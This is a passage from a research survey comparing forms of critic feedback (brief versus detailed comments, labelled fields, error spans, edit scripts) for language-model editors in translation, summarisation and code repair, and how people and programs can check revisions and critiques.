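*Feedback as an Interface* comes much closer to a fair comparison. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 English sentences from the British parliamentary record and 1,000 German sentences from the Bundestag's. Seven open models, with roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters, translated the English into German, Spanish and Chinese, and the German into English, Spanish and Chinese. Each model then scored all the translations, including its own, from 0 to 100. Liu and colleagues requested only a score, so the feedback was whatever explanation the model added.

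That produced 294,000 pieces of feedback. For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues took an evenly spread subset of 29,400, and another model rewrote each one in seven styles that were meant to preserve the critic's judgement. The original translator then revised its translation using one version at a time, and was allowed to leave the text unchanged.

In one example, a German text says that heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the translation says "more than any other single factor". The brief feedback names this error and one other, and recommends fixing them. The detailed version also explains how each phrase differs from the German. The version with labelled fields has an overall verdict, key reasons, a recommendation and a rating.

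xCOMET, a model that estimates translation quality, scored the revisions. Multiplied by 100, the averages were:

| Version of the feedback | xCOMET |
|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 83.69 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Single paragraph of prose | 83.43 |
| Brief | 83.30 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |
| Detailed | 80.67 |

Labelled fields beat prose by only 0.26 points, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for that difference. Changing the critic had a larger effect. With unrewritten comments, the average was 81.40 when a model judged its own translations and 83.32 with the best other critic for each translator and language direction. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best critics after seeing the results.

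Brief feedback outperformed detailed feedback by 2.63 points (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 3.05), and did so in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction. This is the study's best-supported result because both versions of the feedback came from the same comments.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the brief versions, on average about 45% as long as the originals, also left out supporting detail by design. The brief versions still did better in a statistical model that controlled for length, but the researchers did not test brief and detailed versions of equal length. They suggest two possible explanations for the result: extra detail may lead the editor to pursue several targets at once, or brief feedback may resemble the direct instructions these models were trained on.

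The labelled fields contain comments rather than executable edits. In the heart disease example, the recommendation is to revise the comparative phrase and the final sentence, which no ordinary program could do. A language model wrote the revised translation in every condition, so the scores of 83.69 and 83.43 compare two layouts of a comment and provide no evidence about edit scripts.

### Whether the feedback improved the translations

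The original translations averaged 83.46 across all 42,000, whereas the scores for rewritten feedback come from the smaller subset. Comparing these scores suggests that labelled fields improved the translations slightly and brief feedback made them slightly worse, but only if the original translations in the subset had a similar average. All seven versions would have lowered the quality if that average was 84, or raised it if it was 80.

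The figure of 82.13 for unrewritten comments also comes from the full set. Brief feedback scored 83.30, which suggests that it did better than the comments it came from. In a smaller experiment with 1,800 examples per condition, however, unrewritten comments averaged 81.9 after one round and brief ones 79.4. This experiment used only three translators and two language directions, so the order may differ elsewhere, but it makes the apparent advantage of brief feedback in the main figures hard to trust.

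Paraphrasing feedback may in itself make revisions worse. When a model rewrote the feedback but kept it close to the original wording, the revisions scored 1.87 points lower than those made with the original feedback on the same examples. All seven styles went through a rewriting step, so comparing them with one another is safer than comparing any of them with the original feedback.

In a separate test on 2,700 examples, the translators produced second versions without any feedback. These scored 0.39 points higher than the original translations, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.70. The paper does not compare these versions with ones produced from rewritten feedback on the same examples, so it is unclear whether any of the seven feedback styles was better than no feedback.

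Liu and colleagues repeated two of the comparisons with MetricX, another automatic measure, on 1,008 examples. Brief feedback again beat detailed feedback, by 0.54 points on the MetricX scale (interval 0.32 to 0.76). Labelled fields, which had scored 1.56 points higher than unrewritten comments on xCOMET, did no better than them on MetricX (difference −0.04, interval −0.15 to 0.07).

Brief feedback also scored higher without the rewriting step. When the prompt called for brief or detailed feedback from the start, the averages were 68.42 for brief and 67.27 for detailed, on a different mix of 5,400 examples. This setup is closer to how someone would use the finding, although a critic may reach a different judgement when it has to write more.

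Finally, Liu and colleagues checked whether the rewrites had kept the critic's judgement. Two models compared 84 rewrites with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. Of these rewrites, 81 preserved the main issue, 81 preserved the recommendation, and 80 added no unsupported complaint. Only 70 were faithful by a strict standard that also covered severity and important detail.

Negative rewrites passed the strict test least often, in 7 of 12 cases. One turned a comment with a score of 95 out of 100 and a small reservation about style into general disapproval. Labelled and brief versions sometimes dropped quotations or numbers. Overall, about one rewrite in six changed something besides the form, which could easily affect a difference as small as the one between fields and prose.

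### Translation errors at three levels of detail

*Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, by Ki and Carpuat (2024), varies the content of the feedback as well as its form. The feedback ranges from a general request, to a quality score, to marked error spans. The editors were LLaMA-2 models, and the main test had 1,000 faulty translations for each of three language pairs.

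**Prompted editors.** The table shows COMET scores for the 7-billion-parameter model without special training. COMET compares a revision with a reference translation.

| Language pair and prompt | Draft | General request | Score | Human-marked spans | Spans marked by xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, no examples | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| English to German, no examples | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
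| English to Russian, no examples | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Chinese to English, ten examples | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| English to German, ten examples | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| English to Russian, ten examples | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Without examples in the prompt, the editor did better with a general request than with errors that people had marked. With ten examples, the difference nearly vanished. In a comparison on 200 translations per language pair, stating only an error's severity worked about as well as also giving its location and type, so the editor apparently made little use of the location.

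The spans from xCOMET did best, but the comparison is unfair. Ki and Carpuat gave xCOMET the reference translation when it marked the errors, and COMET then scored the revisions against that same reference. The spans may have contained hints about the reference that the other messages lacked.

All these drafts had a known error. In a further test with 200 error-free translations, the 7B editor made the translations worse with every type of feedback. For Russian, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.85 with a general request, 0.84 with a score and 0.87 with the detailed format. The 13B model did much less harm, and its average was 0.91 with all three.

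**Fine-tuned editors.** Ki and Carpuat then trained the 7B model on either general requests or human-marked spans, but not on scores. The last column of this table shows editors trained separately for each language pair.

| Language pair | Prompted, general request and ten examples | Fine-tuned, general request | Fine-tuned, marked spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
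| English to German | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| English to Russian | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

After fine-tuning, editors given marked spans scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than editors given a general request. Part of this gap arose because fine-tuning on general requests left the editor worse than one that had only ten examples in its prompt. Compared with that ten-example editor, the fine-tuned editor with spans scored 0.03 higher on Chinese, the same on German and 0.01 higher on Russian.

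The training examples also don't teach the editor to change only the marked error. In one published example, the message marks a single minor error, in the German word for "memorial meetings", but the target rewrites nearly the whole sentence. Human raters, who checked 50 translations for each language pair, noticed that the fine-tuned model changed more than the marked errors. They generally preferred its revisions to the drafts, though several felt that the Russian revisions had lost some of the original's nuance. The raters didn't compare these revisions with ones made from a general request, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the marked spans helped.

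The prompted results seem to conflict with LLMRefine, where an untrained editor did best with detailed marks. LLMRefine used a PaLM 2 editor and a different critic, and measured the revisions differently. An editor may need more ability or special training to use a marked span well.

### Instructions and explanations: DeFacto

*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeFacto, a dataset that can be used to compare feedback that says what to change with feedback that says what is wrong. Annotators read 2,561 machine-written summaries of news articles and found factual errors in 1,821. For each faulty summary, they explained the error, wrote instructions for fixing it, and then edited the summary themselves.

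One summary named the programme *Planet Earth II*, which the article did not mention. The annotator pointed this out in the explanation and wrote an instruction to remove the information about *Planet Earth II*. The annotators wrote their instructions from templates for removing, adding, replacing, modifying or rewriting information. The instructions resemble edit operations, but they describe the information instead of quoting exact words, so a program couldn't apply them.

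The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter editor called T0pp with different combinations of feedback. ROUGE-1 measures overlap with the annotator's edited summary, while DAE and QAFactEval estimate how well the article supports the summary.

| Feedback to the editor | ROUGE-1 | DAE | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, unrevised | 75.98 | 0.704 | 1.837 |
| None | 77.04 | 0.835 | 2.248 |
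| Explanation | 81.83 | 0.899 | 2.437 |
| Instructions | 88.74 | 0.904 | 2.470 |
| Both | 89.22 | 0.911 | 2.465 |

Instructions produced summaries much closer to the annotators' own than explanations did. This is unsurprising, because the annotators followed those instructions when they edited. If the article doesn't support a name in the summary, an editor could remove the name or replace it with a supported one. The instruction specifies which edit the annotator made, but an explanation may not.

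Instructions and explanations were nearly equal on factual accuracy. With a smaller version of the editor, explanations did slightly better on both measures. So the evidence supports using instructions to steer an editor to a particular repair, but shows little difference between the two forms when any accurate repair is acceptable.

Precise instructions also limited over-editing. GPT-3.5, prompted without special training, scored 36.75 for overlap when it fixed summaries without instructions and 72.22 when it had the human instructions. Its DAE score rose much less, from 0.892 to 0.910, so the instructions mainly stopped it from rewriting acceptable text.

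Instructions from a trained critic were far less useful than human instructions. They raised T0pp's DAE score from 0.835 to 0.859, compared with 0.904 for human instructions. Human judges found 39% of the critic's instructions useful for correcting the errors and another 31% partly useful.

The order reversed when one model wrote its own feedback before revising. T0pp scored 0.867 on DAE when it wrote an explanation first, 0.835 when it went straight to the revision and 0.804 when it wrote instructions first. A human instruction gives the editor a good decision, but a model that writes its own instruction may commit to a bad edit before it has worked out what is wrong. The study did not test this explanation. The pattern was less clear in the smaller models, and in one of them both kinds of feedback helped.

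### Failed tests in code repair

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, ran a pilot study on feedback for repairing computer programs. They used three language models and varied what they call the feedback's content and form.

One experiment on the content of feedback compared two descriptions of the same failure. The first gave a failing input, the program's output and the correct output. The second stated the general rule that the program broke, such as that a sorted list must never decrease. On hard competition problems, 28.1% of programs were correct before repair, 32.0% after repair with the ordinary test result and 36.2% after repair with the rule. The rule seems to have helped the models fix the cause instead of patching one case, but it also gave them information that they would have had to infer from the test result.

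By form, He and colleagues mean the complexity of the failing example. They collected several inputs that exposed the same bug and chose among them by length, running time or the number of lines of code they exercised. Short inputs worked best overall. On easy competition problems, feedback from the shortest input raised accuracy by 13.2 percentage points and feedback from the longest by 9.1. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. (The hard-problem baseline in this experiment was 10.5%, so these gains can't be set beside the percentages for the broken rule.)

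These results fit the finding that brief comments help translators, but a short failing input may also expose the bug more directly than a long one, which would help even if the model had no trouble with long messages. The experiment also doesn't compare prose with edits, since both kinds of feedback it tests describe a failure and leave the model to write all the new code.

### Edits and prose with the same diagnosis

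A brief search of papers since June 2025 found no experiment that gave an editor the same diagnosis both as executable edits and as prose. The search was not specifically for value-related faults, so a suitable study may exist.

The nearest match was an informal trial in *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025). To improve a model's choice of what a table comparing research papers should cover, the researchers tried paragraph-length comments, a single edit aimed at the largest error, and lists of items to add, remove or modify. The single edit worked best. The researchers don't say whether the lists beat the paragraphs, and the amount of advice changed along with its form, so the result is more relevant to how much feedback to give than to whether it should be an edit or a comment.

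The work on value violations in *Second Thoughts* doesn't settle the question either, because the messages it compared differed in content, as did those in *RefineBench*. The best evidence that presentation has any effect is therefore that brief comments worked better than detailed ones in translations by fairly small models. That result gives no reason to expect a script to repair an insult or dangerous advice better than a comment would, or the other way round.

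A direct test could use the reply about the blood pressure tablets and many others like it. One editor would revise each draft four times from scratch, using a different message each time:

- an edit script
- prose that dictates the same changes in the same words
- prose that gives the reasons but no replacement words
- no message

Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of the feedback's form. The third would show the effect of having the critic give reasons and leave the wording to the editor. A program could also apply the script, and comparing its output with the editor's would reveal any mistakes the editor made in following it.

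The raters should not see the messages. They would judge whether the editor fixed each fault and whether it damaged anything else. They would not use a reference answer, since a kind and safe reply can take many forms. Some of the diagnoses should be wrong, because a form of feedback that makes a good critic more effective may also make a bad critic more effective.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the script and the matching prose led to different verdicts on 20% of drafts, and one form's success rate was 5 percentage points higher. Researchers would need about 625 drafts for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the usual calculation for paired results. They would need more if raters often disagreed about whether a reply was respectful.

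## What people can check in edits and in comments

Someone who has a draft, a critic's message and the revision may want to know three things:

- **Diagnosis.** Is the reported fault really a fault?
- **Compliance.** Does the revision do what the message asked?
- **Result.** Is the revised text good?

A critic's comment can give a false reason and still lead the editor to improve the reply. Suppose a critic asks the editor to delete the claim that the father's dizziness always passes within a week, on the grounds that blood pressure tablets never cause dizziness. The reason is false, but if the editor complies, the reply improves. A reader who saw only the improved reply might think the critic had been right.

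Kim and colleagues compared critics and editors on three separate measures. One judge scored the comment without seeing the revision, another scored how well the revision carried out the comment, and a benchmark's own evaluator scored the gain in quality. In some cases an editor followed a larger critic's comments less faithfully than a smaller critic's, even though the first judge had rated the larger critic's comments higher.

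Those judges were language models. An ordinary program can check much less:

| Question | Edit script | Spans and labels | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Only that the quoted words are in the draft | The same | Very little |
| Compliance | Everything, by applying the script and comparing the texts | Whether the marked text changed and the rest stayed the same | Explicit demands, such as a word limit |
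| Result | Fixed rules, such as a maximum length or a test that code must pass | The same | The same |

The last row doesn't vary because the quality of a text doesn't depend on how the critic described the faults in its draft. The first row has exceptions, such as sums, where a program can compute the right answer.

A model can take over some of the remaining checks, but it may miss the same faults as the editor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between two revisions by a smaller model, only one of which fixed a planted fault. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on faults it could fix without a comment, and 72.2% of the time on faults it could fix only with one.

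### Changes outside the marked text

The prompt in *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) tells a translation editor to correct only the flagged errors and keep everything else exactly as it is. A program can check whether the editor obeyed:

1. Cut the marked spans out of the draft and keep the remaining pieces in order.
2. Check that the revision starts with the first piece, ends with the last, and has the others in the same order in between.
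3. If a piece is missing or altered, show it to a person.

Suppose the critic marks "is being an idiot" and "always passes within a week" in the reply about the tablets. The remaining pieces are "Your father", ". The dizziness" and ". Tell him to start again."

| Revision | Check |
|---|---|
| Your father has a fair complaint. The dizziness may have another cause. Tell him to start again. | Pass |
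| Your father has a fair complaint. The dizziness may have another cause. Ask him to start again. | Fail |
| Your father has a fair complaint. Tell him to start again. | Fail |
| Your father has a fair complaint. The dizziness proves that the tablets are working. Tell him to start again. | Pass |

The third revision fails because the editor sensibly deleted the whole sentence about dizziness, including two words the critic hadn't marked. A failure is therefore a reason to look at the revision, not to reject it automatically. The fourth revision passes although it makes a new false claim.

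The program can also measure how much unmarked text the editor changed. The draft has 12 unmarked words, counting full stops as words. The second revision changes one of them (8%) and the third removes three (25%). None of the four revisions adds the advice to ask a pharmacist, because the critic didn't mark a place for it. An empty span would mark a place where the editor could insert it.

Checking whether the meaning has stayed the same is harder. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) needed rewrites of research papers with the claims unchanged, and found that preserving the numbers wasn't enough. None of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed its checks. Some changed hedges or described planned work as finished. The study then switched to editing and checking one paragraph at a time.

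Deliberately removing a particular piece of evidence from a paragraph was also difficult. Only 102 of 198 attempts passed the checks, because the others removed too much or left the paragraph incoherent. One of the researchers inspected 79 other texts that had passed and judged all of them valid. This suggests that the checks are reliable about what they accept, although a second reader would have made the evidence stronger.

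### Two good edits that clash

Each edit can be sound and the combination still wrong. Suppose the reply about the father's tablets contains this advice:

> Someone should go with your father to his appointment. Someone should stay with your mother while he is out.

A critic finds "someone" too vague. Edit A replaces the first "Someone" with "You", and edit B does the same to the second.

| Accepted | Text |
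|---|---|
| A only | You should go with your father to his appointment. Someone should stay with your mother while he is out. |
| B only | Someone should go with your father to his appointment. You should stay with your mother while he is out. |
| Both | You should go with your father to his appointment. You should stay with your mother while he is out. |

Each edit alone gives the user one clear job, but together they require the user to be in two places at once. A program that checks only for overlapping edits, ungrammatical sentences and changes to unmarked words would find nothing wrong.

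Checking five edits for clashes means comparing ten pairs, and checking 27 means comparing 351. Three edits can clash even when no two of them do. It is much quicker to accept the edits that look right and then read the whole text once.

A comment could prevent the problem by instructing the editor to specify who does each job and not to assign both jobs to the user. An edit script could also prevent it if the notation let the critic mark two edits as alternatives. Either way, the critic has to detect the clash first.

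### Whether the comment caused the revision

An edit doesn't include its reason, so the deletion of the dizziness claim looks the same whether the critic thought the claim was unsupported or dismissive. The reason matters to someone deciding whether to accept the edit. If the claim only lacked support, a note from the father's doctor might justify putting it back.

A comment can explain why a text should change, but even a convincing comment may have had no effect on the revision. For example, a comment may point out that "idiot" is rude, but most editors can see that without it. If one model writes both the comment and the revision, the same judgement may have produced both.

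The way to find out is to remove the comment and revise the same draft again. Because an editor's output varies, each version needs several runs. For any particular change,

effect of the comment = share of revisions with the change when the editor has the comment − share when it doesn't

Here are invented results for a comment that describes all three faults in the reply, with ten runs of each kind:

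| Change | With the comment | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the insult | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Removes the dizziness claim | 9 | 7 | 20 points |
| Adds advice to ask a pharmacist | 9 | 2 | 70 points |

The comment may explain the insult perfectly, but it made no difference there. Its main effect was to add the missing advice.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a test of this kind with planted faults. Their results suggest that Gemini would have made roughly nine in ten of its successful repairs without instructions. For the smaller Qwen model, the share was about 55%, according to the figures in the paper's text. A good explanation alongside a strong editor's repair is therefore weak evidence that the editor needed the explanation.

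Saunders and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2022. Their model revised summaries with and without one of its own critiques. The critiques helped only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked better.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested a reasoning model with and without a stage in which it criticises its own answer. The stage helped in most settings, most clearly with a small Qwen model, whose score on 500 maths problems rose from 55.6% to 58%. On the AIME 2025 competition, the same model went from solving none of the 30 problems to solving two (6.67%). *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) makes the same comparison with a tiny critic (600 million parameters) to test whether even weak criticism improves a second attempt.

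### Changing the comment instead of removing it

Removing a comment also removes the hint that something is wrong. Altering it gives more specific information:

| Alteration | Expected effect if the editor uses the content |
|---|---|
| Replace it with "Something is wrong with this reply." | Fewer of the right repairs |
| Use a comment written about another draft | Fewer of the right repairs, and perhaps some odd ones |
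| Say the same thing in other words | Little change |
| Change "pharmacist" to "nurse" | The revision mentions a nurse |

Researchers already run similar tests on the reasoning that models write before an answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes tests that paraphrase the reasoning, cut it short, insert mistakes or replace it with dots. If the answer stays the same after each of the last three changes, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

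The last alteration in the table provides the strictest test, because people can predict a particular change from it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks where such predictions are exact. In one kind of task, a model fills in a marking scheme for a student's answer and then gives a grade, which should be the sum of the marks. The researchers change the marks and check whether the grade changes to match. No such rule determines the correct revision for "write something kinder", so a test on that comment could show that the revision changed but not that it changed correctly.

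Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to revision by keeping the draft fixed and varying only the number of words to add or cut. Each model showed its own pattern, which held on new texts. Gemma 2 9B followed the requests fairly closely in both directions, while Qwen3 32B tended to add too few words and could cut too many. Jiang and colleagues also found that removing the earlier conversation changed how the models edited, even with the same draft and feedback, so a test of a comment has to keep the conversation fixed as well.

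Some studies alter comments during training instead. *CriticGen* trains one model to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and then a better answer. When the model was trained on all four, 73.54% of its rewrites were improvements. Removing the reasons from training lowered this to 60.48%, and removing the suggestions lowered it to 61.57%. This is good evidence that learning to write reasons and suggestions made the model better at rewriting, but it doesn't show that a particular reason led to a particular rewrite.

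*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compares models trained on the same answers and corrections but with different critiques. One model got relevant critiques, one got critiques from unrelated problems, and one got a fixed sentence saying the answer was incorrect. They scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on GSM8K, respectively. The critiques seem not to have mattered, but the model had scored 85.3% before this training, so the test left little room for any of them to help.

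*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) points out that if someone edits a model's reasoning and the answer changes, the model may be reacting to a text that no longer makes sense. The change therefore doesn't prove that the original reasoning produced the original answer. The same doubt applies when a person corrects the edits in Second Thoughts and the reply changes. It matters less with a separate editor model, whose job is to read the critic's message and act on it.

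### Critiques that help people find flaws

Critic models can also help people check text. In a study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, labellers looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles, either unaided or with up to eight model-written critiques that they could use, edit or ignore.

With help, people found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though they also found more serious ones.

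The model's critiques might have led people to make false complaints. To check, Saunders and colleagues had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hidden flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted complaints valid and 71% of the assisted ones. The critiques therefore helped people find flaws without noticeably lowering their standards, though people using them still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

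In a further experiment, the model also supplied quotations, and the screen highlighted the passages each critique was about. This did not change how many flaws people found. It saved them a little under a minute, evidently by helping them find the passage under discussion. A simple program that highlighted the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text also saved them a little under a minute.

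Saunders and colleagues also measured whether a model can recognise flaws that it doesn't state. The model wrote two summaries, and they chose between them in two ways:

- **Recognising.** They picked the summary that the model thought less likely to contain a flaw, using its probability for a plain yes or no.
- **Stating.** The model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the summary with the less damaging critique won.

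Choosing summaries by yes-or-no scores gave better results than choosing them by critiques, and the gap was about the same for larger and smaller models. The same was true of logic puzzles. On sums and reading questions, the critiques did better, perhaps because a perfect checker removed the model's false critiques.

The model may have responded partly to things other than identifiable flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could have learned to recognise labellers' writing styles and to expect more faults from some labellers than others. A critic may also detect a real problem but fail to explain it. In either case, the draft may still be flawed even if a reader finds none of the comments convincing.

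### Real bugs and invented ones

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that reviews code. CriticGPT quotes part of the code and comments on it, so its feedback combines marked spans with prose.

Contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of that code, and the ratings were used to train CriticGPT. In tests, CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent around 50 minutes on a review and could run the code. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

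But CriticGPT also invented many more bugs than people did and made more trivial complaints. The two problems are connected, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is a reward model's score for the critique, h is the number of passages it quotes, and λ sets how much to favour longer lists. Suppose a critique with two quotations scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.7. When λ is 0.05 the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95, and when λ is 0.2 the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. (These scores are made up.)

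McAleese and colleagues didn't know the best balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones. A longer list of comments may be worth reading for a person who can dismiss a false complaint in a few seconds. An editor model that acts on every comment would do better with a shorter list, because each invented bug could lead it to change working code.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented or trivial complaints, but they still had more false complaints than reviews by contractors working alone.

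CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person read its critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Reviewers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the critic had selected suspicious answers and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers. Still, it seems to have found many faults that the original raters missed.

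### Error marks in professional translation

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested error marks without comments. Of the study's 42 professional translators, 24 corrected the same machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no marks. Others saw marks from a trained critic, marks where the translation model had been uncertain, or marks where at least two of three earlier translators had made a change.

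None of these marks made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those who used marks were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, but two thirds were faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suspect that translators take time to check a marked medical term but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

Overall quality also differed little. But Sarti and colleagues had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers, and translators who had marks edited 16–20% more of them than translators who didn't.

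To test whether the marks caused the edits, the study also checked how often translators changed the same words without seeing the marks. This table covers the marks based on earlier translators' changes. The figures for unmarked text are the paper's published rates divided by its published ratios.

| Translators | Marked text edited | Unmarked text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, marks visible | 37% | 8% |
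| Italian, marks hidden | 18% | 3% |
| Dutch, marks visible | 26% | 6% |
| Dutch, marks hidden | 28% | 11% |

The Italian translators edited both marked and unmarked text more when they could see the marks. The Dutch translators edited the marked text about as often as when the marks were hidden, but changed less of the unmarked text. They may have made fewer unnecessary changes, or they may have trusted the marks and read the unmarked text less carefully. Each row represents only three translators, so individual habits could explain much of the difference.

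Most translators said the marks hadn't influenced their editing, which is hard to reconcile with the logs, especially for the Italian group. Several complained that the marks were distracting or too inaccurate to rely on, and even the marks based on other professionals' edits convinced only one person that they were useful. Sarti and colleagues suggest adding proposed corrections, which would at least show translators what problem each mark referred to.

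### How carefully people check

More recent studies give reason to doubt that people examine a model's suggestions before approving them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts for subjective qualities, and some of them saw labels suggested by a model. The suggestions made these people more confident but not faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded models against these labels, the models appeared much more accurate than they did against labels from people working alone.

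The earlier results from OpenAI apply less clearly to judgments such as whether a reply is kind enough. Saunders and colleagues could show that their critiques helped because they knew where some of the flaws were. For kindness, there is no known answer to check against, so people who agree with a critic may have been persuaded without being right.

Showing exactly what changed makes edits easier to check but doesn't ensure that people check them. *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of a writing assistant, found that highlighted changes helped people compare versions and feel more in control. Many still accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though they had to confirm each change in a dialogue box.

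*Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a field experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, in which comments from a language model made human reviewers' own comments more specific and easier to act on. A specific comment can still be wrong, so the experiment is evidence that the reviews became clearer, but not necessarily more accurate.

Acceptance rates are also weak evidence of how carefully people review edits. On the programming site Stack Overflow, where people review every suggested edit, *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) found that they accept 84.33%. Someone who approved everything without reading it would match the reviewers' decisions about five times in six. A better test is to include a few edits with known faults, as the translation study did with its 13 errors, and count how many the reviewers approve.
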